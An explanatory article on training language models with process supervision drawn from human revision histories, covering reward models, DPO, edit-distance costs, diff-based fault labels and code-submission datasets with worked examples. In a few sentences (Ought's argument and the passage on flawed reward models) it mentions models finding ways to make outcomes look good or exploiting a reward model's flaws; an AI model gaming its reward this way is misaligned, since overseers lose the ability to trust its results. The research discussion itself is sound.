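# Learning from human revision histories as a source of process supervision

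## What are revision histories and process supervision?

A revision history is the ordered series of versions of a piece of work, with any recorded times, verdicts and comments. Programming sites keep these histories for resubmitted programs, and code repositories keep them for proposed changes. Language models mostly learn from finished work, which shows little of how a person produced it, so some researchers have begun to train models on the unfinished versions too.

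In an invented example, a problem on a contest site requires a program that reads up to 200,000 whole numbers and counts the pairs of equal ones. A programmer's first attempt compares every number with every other, and the site rejects it with "time limit exceeded". The second attempt counts how often each value occurs and adds c × c / 2 (rounded down) to the total for each value that occurs c times. The site rejects it with "wrong answer". The third attempt adds c × (c − 1) / 2 instead, and the site accepts it.

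Someone who sees only the third program learns one way to solve the problem. The first attempt also shows that comparing every pair is correct but far too slow for this input size, since 200,000 numbers make about 20 billion pairs. The second attempt shows a plausible formula that fails whenever a value repeats. Comparing it with the accepted version shows that the error is in that formula, because the rest of the program is unchanged.

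Real histories are messier. For *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) collected programs that students had written on Pencil Code, a free teaching site. Each record holds a student identifier, a title and every program the student ran, in order and with timestamps. A student drawing a snowman might start with one circle, run the program, realise they don't fully understand coordinates, work them out and then experiment with colours. Almost none of these steps can be seen in the final code.

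### Judging the result and judging the steps

Outcome supervision is training on a judgement of only the final result, such as the word "accepted" for the third program. Process supervision is training on judgements of the steps that lead to the result, as when a teacher goes through the second program line by line and marks only the counting formula as wrong. In the formal version in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), the learner receives a reward for each step under process supervision but only the total under outcome supervision. In practice, a learner who knows only that a twenty-line program failed has to work out which line caused the failure.

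Developers usually pass these judgements on through a reward model, a second model that they train to score work. An outcome reward model gives one probability, that the final answer is right. A process reward model scores each step: it might give 0.98 to the line that counts the values and 0.10 to the faulty formula below it. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the score of step t is

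p_t = PRM([q, x_1, …, x_(t−1)], x_t)

where q is the question and the x's are the steps. Training pushes p_t towards 1 for steps labelled correct and towards 0 for the others. Developers then use the scores to pick the best of many candidate solutions, or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Picking between whole solutions takes a single number for each, and the usual choices are the product of the step scores or their minimum. Suppose the question is how many pairs four equal numbers make. A solution has three steps: each of the 4 numbers can pair with 3 others; that makes 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs; each pair appears twice, so the answer is 6. If the model scores the steps 0.99, 0.98 and 0.60, then

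product = 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60 ≈ 0.58, minimum = 0.60.

If each score is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole solution is right. The minimum rates a solution by its weakest step. The two rules can rank solutions differently. A rival solution with scores of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 has a product of 0.51 and a minimum of 0.80, so it ranks lower by the product but higher by the minimum. The product also slightly penalizes long solutions, because every extra step multiplies in another number below 1.

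The three submissions can also be used for training in other ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to reproduce chosen example answers, such as the accepted program when given the problem statement. A preference pair is two answers to the same task with one marked as better, such as the third program over the second. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. The second program is also a near-miss negative, a wrong attempt that differs from a right one in only a few places, so a model can learn more from it than from an empty file.

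Mid-training comes before fine-tuning and uses much more data. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bridge between general pretraining and fine-tuning, meant to strengthen chosen skills such as mathematics or coding. The term has no standard definition. The working definition in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) is a phase that mixes specialised material with general text, using more data than fine-tuning but less than pretraining. An example would be training a model at this stage on millions of traces, where a trace is a whole revision history used as one training sequence.

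### Where the idea of judging steps came from

Part of the early case for process supervision was about safety. In *The spectrum* (2022), Ought, a research organisation working on AI-assisted reasoning, argued that AI systems should earn trust the way the James Webb Space Telescope did. Engineers expected the telescope to work because they understood its plan and its parts, even though they had no record of similar telescopes to go by. Ought gave two reasons. For many long-term tasks, such as forecasting over decades, nobody can collect outcomes in time to train on them. And a capable system rewarded for good-looking outcomes will eventually find ways to make outcomes look good.

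DeepMind published the first thorough experiment later that year. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two models on grade-school word problems. One learned to imitate human-written solutions, and the other learned only from whether its final answers were right. Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 22.3% and 23.5%, but among solutions with correct answers, human raters found a mistaken step in 11.4% of the first model's and 19.8% of the second's. One outcome-trained solution reached the right number of face masks by stating that "there are 2 days in a day". The rates of mistaken steps are rough because raters often disagreed about whether a solution with a correct answer contained an error. The second model's rate is 7.9% if both raters had to see the mistake and 31.7% if only one did.

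A side result from Uesato and colleagues complicates the case for step labels. Their reward model trained only on final-answer labels agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Checking the steps was apparently easier to learn than working out the answer. They warned that this might be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. More recently, *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method that rewards a model only for judging final outcomes correctly, which also improves the model's judgement of individual steps.

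*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, GPT-4, and harder, competition-style problems. People labeled each step of machine-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and in most of the work they stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. When the process reward model chose among 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, its choice was right on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. Scoring each solution by the minimum of its step scores instead of their product gave nearly the same result, 77.6%. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote among the candidates.

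A further test used recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams, published too late for the model to have seen them. With 100 candidates per question, the process reward model picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. The test was small, with 234 questions by the counts for each exam, and the process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model was 18 points in calculus but only 4 on the competition questions.

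The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them does not by itself settle which kind of supervision is better. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the training solutions were identical and only the labels differed, with the large process reward model supplying the labels instead of humans. Process supervision performed better at every training set size. They also saw no real conflict with the DeepMind result, because in their data too, a little process supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), acknowledged that nobody knew how far the finding applied beyond mathematics.

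The way Lightman and colleagues chose solutions to label bears directly on revision histories. They favoured "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their current reward model rated highly but which ended in a wrong answer. In the smaller experiment, they estimated that this kind of selection made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

### What step labels cost

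Step labels are also expensive to collect. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidate annotators, admitted 21, and later discarded the work of 4 who disagreed too often with the others. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to school problems. Lightman and colleagues screened each labeller with a 30-question test and kept checking their work afterwards.

Harder work takes longer to label. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, with several rounds of review. Labeling 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, labeling a dataset the size of PRM800K would take about 215,000 hours.

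A cheaper alternative to human annotation is to label steps by sampling. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) take a solution up to a given step and have a model finish it several times. The step gets a "hard" label of 1, meaning good, if any continuation reaches the known right answer. The "soft" label is the share of continuations that do, so a step from which 3 of 8 succeed gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. The hard labels matched human ones on 86% of 160 hand-checked steps. Wang and colleagues used this method to build a training set four times the size of PRM800K, and on competition problems it produced a better reward model for their purposes. They attribute this partly to the larger size and partly to the fact that PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, while they were judging solutions from other models.

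Labelling steps by sampling continuations can still take a lot of computing. In *Beyond the First Error* (2025), labelling close to a million steps with eight continuations each took about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours. Some methods reduce this work by using binary search to find the first error. If continuations from the middle of a wrong solution can still succeed, the first error probably lies in the second half (*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, 2025).

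A more serious problem is that a sampled label forecasts eventual success rather than whether the step is correct. A strong model can recover from a wrong step, and a weak one can go wrong after a right one. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by training similar reward models on different labels and having them find the first wrong step in a solution. They scored the models by F1, which balances catching errors against accepting correct solutions.

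| Source of the step labels | Training examples | F1 at finding the first error | Accuracy when picking from 8 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations (new set) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels were clearly better for finding errors, even with the least data. The new sampled set did one point better than human labels at picking the best of eight solutions, which makes sense because that test checks only final answers, and sampled labels predict final answers. A plain majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all four. With sampled labels, the step scores are forecasts of the same event, so multiplying them makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues found that for reward models trained on these labels, the last step's score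 worked better than the product or the minimum.

A reward model can outperform one trained on human labels. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the examples on which sampling and a judging model agreed about where the error was, their reward model scored 73.5, well above the human-labelled one of the same size. A new source of step labels has to beat that figure, not just the lower score from PRM800K's human labels. There is more room for improvement on harder material, since the larger version of the same reward model scored 78.3 on the older test but 37.3 on the olympiad solutions of Pandit and colleagues. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) still lists getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human annotation as the central challenge for process reward models. Bad labels also cause problems later, because a model trained against a flawed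 reward model can learn to exploit its flaws. *VeriGate* (2026) gives this risk as its reason for not relying on such scores alone.

### Errors that people have already corrected

Training on revision histories rests on the idea that people already do this labelling when they revise, because correcting a mistake also marks where it was. Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators instructions that come close to describing a revision. A step was a major mistake if it was incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution "without undoing that step". Programmers, writers and mathematicians undo such steps every day, and some of their tools record the changes.

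This involves two claims that need different evidence. One is that revision histories supply near-miss negatives, which are wrong versions that are almost right. This is clearly true of the invented contest program, because the site rejected one version and accepted another that differs in a single expression. Finding such a negative requires only a trustworthy verdict and two similar versions. The 2.6-fold gain from convincing wrong answers is a reason to want such examples, though a model made those errors, not a person.

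Machines can also make near misses. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) describes chains of reasoning with a deliberate first error, which a symbolic checker verifies. Pandit and colleagues object to planted errors in general because such errors may not resemble the ones that arise naturally. The errors in a revision history did arise naturally, but people made them, and the model in training may make different ones.

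The other claim, that histories supply step labels, requires much more, because somebody has to infer that what changed was wrong and what stayed was right. That inference holds between the second and third contest programs, because the site accepted the result. It fails between the first and second. The programmer rewrote nearly everything, so a line-by-line comparison would mark the whole first program as mistaken, although its logic was correct and it was only too slow. People also rename variables, tidy sentences and change their minds, and they leave in errors they have not noticed.

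The word "step" is ambiguous here. In PRM800K, a step is a line of reasoning inside one solution. In a revision history, it could be a line inside one version or the edit that leads from one version to the next, and a label for one can't serve as a label for the other. A preference pair alone doesn't locate the fault because it ranks two whole versions, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* accordingly treats such preferences as an extension of outcome supervision. According to *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on document revision, many datasets in the field preserve full histories, yet most still rely on human annotators for the labels.

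## How does a pair of versions become a training signal?

A pair of versions has no label, so a developer has to decide what the change between them means before a model can learn from it. Each way of deciding requires an assumption about the person who made the change.

Suppose a contest problem asks for the largest sum of any unbroken block of one or more numbers in a list. For the list 2, −5, 4, 3, the answer is 7, from the block 4, 3. A programmer submits four programs, in which `a` is the list, `first(a)` is its first number and `rest(a)` is everything after that.

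| Line | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `best = 0` | `answer = 0` | `answer = first(a)` | `answer = first(a)` |
| 2 | `cur = 0` | `total = 0` | `total = 0` | `total = first(a)` |
| 3 | `for x in a:` | `for x in a:` | `for x in rest(a):` | `for x in rest(a):` |
| 4 | `cur = max(x, cur + x)` | `total = max(x, total + x)` | `total = max(x, total + x)` | `total = max(x, total + x)` |
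| 5 | `best = max(best, cur)` | `answer = max(answer, total)` | `answer = max(answer, total)` | `answer = max(answer, total)` |
| 6 | `print(best)` | `print(answer)` | `print(answer)` | `print(answer)` |
| Verdict | wrong answer | wrong answer | wrong answer | accepted |

Inside the loop, line 4 keeps the largest sum of a block that ends at the current number, and line 5 keeps the largest sum found so far.

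The first program starts its best sum at 0, so for −3, −1, −2 it prints 0 when the right answer is −1. The second program only renames the variables and fails on the same lists. The third program starts the best sum at the first number, which fixes the original bug, and starts the loop at the second number. But `total` still starts at 0, so the program never adds the first number to the numbers after it, and for the list 5, 3 it prints 5 instead of 8. The fourth program starts `total` at the first number as well.

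The third program contains the right repair but is probably the worst of the four. It would fail more tests than the two programs before it, because long random lists whose best block starts at the first number are much more common than those with only negative numbers.

### Imitating the revised version

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the later version. Training maximises log π(y′ | x), where π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model writes the revised answer y′ when given the task x. This assumes that the person stopped at a version worth copying.

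That is true for the fourth program. However, applying the same rule to every adjacent pair would also train the model to write the second and third programs, which are both wrong. A developer who has verdicts can keep only accepted versions, but this leaves a single example from the history and discards the three failures.

### Preferring the revised version to the earlier one

A preference pair needs a weaker assumption, that the revision made the work better, even if it is still not good. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue this for machine translation in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*. Annotators who compare two translations often give unreliable answers, whereas an editor who corrects a translation intends the second version to be better than the first, so the edit already shows which version the editor prefers.

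DPO is the usual way to train on such pairs. Its loss, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Here x is the task, y_w is the preferred answer, and y_l is the rejected one. π is the model in training, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy from before training. Each fraction measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference model. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and E is the average over all pairs.

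Suppose the fourth program is preferred and the third is rejected. Before training, both fractions are 1, so the model gives the right ordering a probability of σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If training with β = 0.5 makes the fourth program twice as likely as before and the third half as likely, the difference inside σ becomes 0.5 × (log 2 − log ½) = 0.69. The probability of the right ordering rises to 2/3, and the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get more weight in each update.

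The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which each answer has a hidden reward and the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A revision history doesn't record anyone's preferences, so the developer infers them from the order of the versions. In the example, that inference fails twice. The first and second programs behave identically, so that pair teaches the model only to prefer the name `answer` to `best`. The third program is probably worse than the second, so their order gives the wrong preference. The verdicts would help here too, because all three pairs that end in the accepted program have the right order.

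DPO has another weakness that matters for near-miss negatives. Its loss depends only on how the two fractions compare. If the fourth program became half as likely as before and the third became one-eighth as likely, the loss would still be 0.41, even though the model had become worse at writing the correct program. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) contains the same warning that both answers can lose probability while their ratio moves in the right direction. Several research groups have linked this "likelihood displacement" to pairs whose two answers are very similar, according to the overview in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026). Earlier studies cited there also found that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are right.

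The third and fourth programs are such a pair. They are identical up to the value of `total` in line 2. A language model writes from left to right, so the probabilities of that shared opening are the same for both programs and cancel out of the loss. The later lines are also identical, but they follow different openings, so their probabilities do not cancel. DPO can therefore push the model away from correct lines because a faulty line came before them.

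Revised versions also tend to be ones the model would rarely have written itself. For pairs from an outside source, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers. Berger and colleagues likewise got their best translations when they used supervised fine-tuning on the corrected texts before preference training.

Even then, the corrected version may be a poor target. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Amazon, used 24,000 English-to-Hindi examples in which people had corrected the output of older translation systems. The newer model being trained already translated better than the corrected versions in most respects, but the corrections followed the company's style guide more closely. The team measured the share of segments that passed seven quality checks by a language model. SFT on the corrections raised this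 share by 1.8 percentage points, while DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the noise.

Their own objective raised it by 14.9 points. The objective tends to lower the probability of both versions, the uncorrected one more than the corrected one. It also penalises the model if its own original translation becomes less likely, and it limits how far the model's predictions can drift at each token (a word or piece of a word). Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a gain of 13.8 points, but accuracy on the automatic check fell by 5.4 points. On Turkish data that the team had not filtered for style, the gain was 4.6 points. The corrections held useful information that SFT and DPO had mostly failed to extract.

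### Counting the edits as a cost

A developer can ask how much the person had to change instead of which version is better. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A second model can learn to predict this distance from an answer alone, and reinforcement learning can then train the first model to write answers with a low predicted distance. This assumes that people change more when the work is worse.

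In the example, the edit count ranks the failed programs in the wrong order. If every name, number and symbol counts as one token, renaming the variables in the first program took 8 edits, turning the second program into the third took 7, and turning the third into the accepted fourth took 4. The first program therefore looks twice as bad as the third, although it would probably pass more tests. The fourth has an edit count of zero because the programmer left it alone, but the third would also have had a count of zero if the programmer had given up at that point.

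*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a test environment in which a user edits a writing assistant's drafts. The assistant summarises documents or drafts emails for 200 rounds, and its score is the total edit distance, where lower is better. The user, played by GPT-4, has hidden preferences that vary with the kind of document, such as bullet points for encyclopedia pages. GPT-4 first decides whether a draft needs any changes, because when the researchers asked it directly for edits, it edited even satisfactory drafts.

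Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, learns from edits without changing the assistant's weights. Each time a user edits a draft, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain the edits. For a new document, CIPHER looks up the descriptions from similar documents and adds them to the prompt. It required the least editing of the methods they compared. They avoided fine-tuning because training a separate model for every user is expensive, and a fine-tuned model might no longer pass the safety tests that the original had passed.

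A year later, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, tested how closely the edit cost in PRELUDE tracks what the assistant knows about the user. They gave assistants different subsets of the true preferences and compared the accuracy of those preferences with the resulting edit distance. More accurate preferences led to less editing, but only weakly (the correlation was −0.43). The distance varied substantially even between drafts that an assistant had written from the same preferences. And because every satisfactory draft has an edit cost of zero, the score cannot separate a good draft from an excellent one.

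Edit distance is only part of the problem. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues proposed having a language model judge how well a draft shows each preference, but on PRELUDE this measure did no better than edit distance, with a correlation of 0.42. They attribute this partly to PRELUDE's measure of preference accuracy, which does not distinguish partly correct descriptions from fully correct ones, and to preferences that overlap or that the model follows by default. In their redesigned environment, with a new measure of preference quality, the correlation was 0.73 for the judge's scores and −0.11 for edit distance. But the user in that environment writes a separate text instead of editing the draft, so edit distance there does not measure corrections.

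### Marking the changed lines as faulty

The method closest to process supervision labels changed lines as wrong and unchanged lines as right. This assumes that people change only faulty lines and find every fault.

*Less is More* (2025) describes a direct version of this. The version-control program Git compares a buggy program with its corrected version and puts a minus sign before each line that the correction removed or replaced. A model then learns to predict those lines as the location of the bug. For the four submissions, the labels would be:

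| Versions compared | Lines marked as faulty | Line at fault in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 1 |
| Second and third | 1, 3 | 1 |
| Third and fourth | 2 | 2 (or 3) |
| Second and fourth | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| First and fourth | all six | 1 |

Comparing the first and second programs counts a harmless renaming as a correction of five lines, and the replacement for the one faulty line is just as wrong as the original. Leaving out pairs whose later program fails removes this comparison, but the renaming is again counted as a correction when the first program is compared with the fourth, because every line differs. Only three of the ten marks in the three comparisons with the accepted program are right.

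Two of the wrong marks have a subtler cause. Starting `total` at 0 and looping over the whole list were both correct in the second program, and the programmer changed them only to write the solution another way. In the third program, the error comes from the combination of lines 2 and 3, and restoring the old line 3 would have fixed it just as well. The comparison treats whichever line the programmer changed as the error.

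Researchers have several ways to reduce such noise. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes token-level labels that ignore changes to spaces, line breaks and comments. Matching alone misses omissions, because missing code leaves nothing in the old version to mark, so the method also flags the nearest line after any inserted code. This rule can flag correct code. Between the second and fourth programs, for example, line 3 changes only by insertion, so the rule would flag that line or the next one, though both were fine.

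Another option is to filter whole pairs. In *IterPref*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 104,000 programming tasks, on which a language model wrote code and then debugged it until it passed its tests. They paired each final program with an earlier failed version. Simple rules removed some pairs, such as those with more than 20 changed lines, and GPT-4o then removed those that differed only in names, comments or formatting, leaving 59,302 pairs. A pair that mixes renaming with a real repair, like the first and fourth programs, would still pass this filter.

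Wu and colleagues then changed DPO to reward the whole correct program but penalise only the changed lines of the failed one. For the third and fourth programs, it would penalise only `total = 0`, not the correct lines after it. On one 7-billion-parameter coding model, ordinary DPO left the average benchmark score at 45.5%, while the modified version raised it to 48.8%. On another model, which started at 49.3%, ordinary DPO lowered the score to 47.0%, while the modified version raised it to 52.5%. These are good results for using changed lines as labels, though a model had made both the mistakes and the repairs. The idea also works outside code. *Beyond Imitation* (2023) describes fine-tuning on revised answers, weighting words differently depending on whether to encourage, discourage or ignore them.

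These labels would probably be noisy on changes that people made, because a commit (a saved set of changes to a code repository) that fixes a bug often changes other things too. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues, 2020) measured this line by line for 2,328 bugs in 28 Java projects. Four people labelled each changed line, and at least three had to agree. Only 17% to 32% of the changes in bug-fixing commits repaired the bug, because most of the others altered tests or documentation. In production code alone, the share was 66% to 87%.

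So a developer who looks only at production code could expect between one in eight and one in three of these labels to be wrong, a much smaller share than in the invented history. Some uncertainty would remain even with careful checking, since the labellers reached no agreement on 14.3% of the lines in production files, mostly over whether a change belonged to the repair.

### Training on the whole trace

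A model can also learn from the entire history as one sequence. It predicts the first version from the task, then the second from the task and the first version, and so on, and training maximises the sum

log π(v_1 | x) + log π(v_2 | x, v_1) + log π(v_3 | x, v_1, v_2) + log π(v_4 | x, v_1, v_2, v_3)

where v_1 to v_4 are the four programs. This assumes nothing about which version is better. The renaming does no harm as a label, because the model learns only that people sometimes rename things. It also sees how versions relate over time, for instance that the third program kept an old starting value after its author had changed the loop.

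The drawback is that the model also learns to make the mistakes. If asked for a first attempt, it will probably write something like the first program, which fails. Rafailov and colleagues note that a coding assistant should understand common mistakes so that it can correct them, but that its own code should follow the best examples it has seen. A developer can partly reduce this problem by showing the model the full trace but training it only to predict the last version, or by including the verdicts so that the model can distinguish failures from successes.

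The goal can also be to model people's mistakes. Ross and colleagues found that models trained on real student traces predicted students' varied behaviour better than models trained only on final programs or on artificial traces. They could also suggest edits that made a student's code more correct while staying close to the student's style. Training on traces, which include failed attempts, could also improve the final programs the models wrote.

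### Full and partial corrections

Imitation, preference and cost can all use the same edited answer, and Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, worked out when each should do best. In their setting a model writes an answer y to a task x, and a user turns it into y′ with probability q(y′ | x, y). The target is an ideal model π*, which needs little editing but stays close to the original model. Their main assumption about the user is the balance equation:

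q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π*(y′ | x) / π*(y | x)

If the ideal model would write the fourth program nine times as often as the third, users turn the third into the fourth nine times as often as they turn the fourth into the third. The equation allows edits that make a program worse, as long as improvements outnumber them in the right proportion. The analysis also assumes that, from any starting answer, the user has at least some probability γ of reaching the best answer in a single edit.

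Standard theory for DPO assumes that the two answers in a pair are independent samples, which is false when one is a revision of the other. Misra and colleagues show that DPO is still justified if the balance equation holds. In that case, the probability that y′ is the edited version of y, and not the other way round, depends only on the difference between their expected edit costs, as the Bradley–Terry model requires.

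The two assumptions together give what they call a contraction property:

distance(edited answers, π*) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(original answers, π*)

The distance between two models is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of answers. If the original answers are 0.6 from the ideal and γ is 0.9, one round of editing reduces the distance to 0.06 or less. If γ is 0.1, the distance is only guaranteed to fall to 0.54 or less.

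Imitation should do best when people correct answers fully, because SFT learns to produce the edited answers and, with enough data, ends up about as close to the ideal as they are. If users correct only part of what is wrong, more data cannot remove the remaining error, whose bound grows with 1 − γ. Preference learning uses only the direction of each edit, so its bound does not contain γ. But its pairs must cover the kinds of answer that matter, and it needs more examples when coverage is poor. Learning from cost needs no balance equation. It does best when edit cost is a simple function of the answer and the original model already gives reasonable probability to the answers that the ideal model would write.

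A contest history fits these assumptions only loosely. The theory assumes that the probability q depends only on the current version, but a programmer remembers earlier verdicts. It also assumes that the model writes the first version, which in a contest history is written by the programmer.

Misra and colleagues tested the predictions on the summary and email tasks from PRELUDE. Language models simulated all the users. A "strong" user revised each answer to satisfy every hidden preference, while a "weak" user picked only some of them to satisfy each time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, then measured how much editing its answers needed over 200 new tasks. The test user was always strong. The figures are average edit distances per word of the model's answer, so lower is better.

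| Task and training user | Test user | No training | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO losses combined | Choosing among trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, strong | Qwen (same as in training) | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Summaries, weak | Qwen | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Emails, strong | Qwen | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Emails, weak | Qwen | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
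| Summaries, strong | Llama (new) | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Summaries, weak | Llama | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Emails, strong | Llama | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Emails, weak | Llama | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

With the original test user, the summary results fit the theory. SFT was far better than DPO after full corrections and somewhat worse after partial ones, though SFT's results after partial corrections varied a lot between runs. On emails, contrary to the theory, DPO beat SFT even after full corrections. With a different language model as the test user, SFT and DPO were almost equal on summaries after partial corrections. The most consistent support for the theory is that SFT got worse whenever the training user was weak.

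DPO's score of 1.08 is worse than the untrained model's. This may be partly because models trained with DPO, alone or combined with SFT, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repeated text before scoring. They did not test learning from cost because it was too hard to implement.

Combining the two losses gave by far the best summaries, but after partial corrections it was much worse than DPO on emails. The more cautious approach in the last column keeps all the trained models and gradually shifts to whichever one needs the least editing in use. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst failures of SFT and DPO. That may be more useful to someone who has a real revision history but doesn't know how fully its authors corrected their work.

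### Which versions to pair

A history of four versions contains six pairs, and a developer has to choose which to train on. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of adjacent versions with pairs made from the first and last versions. Human annotators marked the passages they disliked in 277 long answers by a Llama model and gave their reasons. The same model, rather than a person, then rewrote those passages one at a time, from left to right, which produced 1,303 single revisions.

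Four people then judged the trained models' answers to 40 new prompts, and the researchers turned 263 comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Training on adjacent pairs gave a rating of 1634, and training on pairs of the original and the final rewrite gave 1612. Ordinary pairs, in which an annotator had chosen between two separate answers, gave 1465. SFT on the final rewrites alone gave 1377, about the same as the model's 1383 before training.

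Adjacent pairs did better than full rewrites, but the difference was not statistically significant and may be partly due to the larger number of pairs. When CH-Wang and colleagues cut the adjacent pairs down to 277, their rating from human judges was 1620, still slightly ahead of full rewrites. With an automatic judge it was 1602, behind the 1617 for full rewrites. The gain over ordinary comparisons was larger, and marking passages as well as choosing between two answers took annotators only 9% longer than choosing alone. However, the comparison between revisions and ordinary comparisons was slightly uneven, because the models trained on revisions had also been through SFT on the final rewrites.

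Plain DPO sometimes failed completely on the adjacent pairs, so the researchers used a variant designed for very similar answers. This variant also lowers the probability of both answers in a pair. The researchers doubt that every step in a chain is an improvement. A half-revised answer can be inconsistent in style or purpose, much as the third contest program combined a new loop with an old starting value.

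## What can models learn from repeated code submissions?

Programming sites keep some of the most useful revision histories because many of them automatically give each attempt a verdict, which at least shows whether a change produced a working program. The large collections vary in how much of each history they preserve, which limits what a model can learn from them.

### What the main collections contain

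*CodeNet* (Puri, Kung et al., 2021) contains 13,916,868 submissions to 4,053 problems from AIZU and AtCoder, two sites that judge programs automatically. The sites accepted 53.6% of the submissions and rejected 29.5% for wrong answers. The rest include programs that crashed, did not compile, or used too much time or memory. Each submission is stored with an anonymous user number, the time it was submitted, the verdict, the running time and the memory used. A developer can therefore put one person's attempts at a problem in order, even if that person never solved it.

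The AIZU data also includes how many tests each program passed. This would help rank failed attempts with the same verdict, such as the second and third programs in the invented history. Puri and colleagues also flag near-duplicate programs.

CodeContests is about as large but has no revision histories. DeepMind built it to fine-tune AlphaCode, its system for solving contest problems (Li, Choi et al., 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). The dataset has 13,328 training problems with an average of 922 human programs each, or about 12.3 million programs, of which about 36% are correct. It separates correct programs from incorrect ones but does not record who wrote each one or in what order. A developer could pair each failure with the most similar correct program, but the two might come from different people. Some of the programs come from CodeNet, so the two datasets'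 totals overlap.

Blackbox followed beginners much more closely. Brown, Kölling and colleagues (2014) describe in *Blackbox* how BlueJ, a Java editor for beginners, sent them a record whenever a consenting user compiled a program, ran it or finished editing a line. Each user had a lasting anonymous number, and the records included the compiler's error messages. An entry for *Blackbox* in Britain's 2021 research assessment gives its size as 64 million sessions from 4.9 million users. According to the survey *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024), researchers selected 1,715,312 pairs of previous and current versions from this data, and 57.39% of the pairs involved a single syntax error.

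Such pairs are the simplest near-miss negatives, but Brown and colleagues could not know what a user was trying to write. A program that compiles can still be wrong. For instance, some beginners put a semicolon right after the condition of an if-statement, which is valid Java but makes the condition useless. Blackbox was also open only to computing education researchers. According to BlueJ's *Blackbox Data Collection Project*, the project had stopped by January 2026, and existing access was due to end in August.

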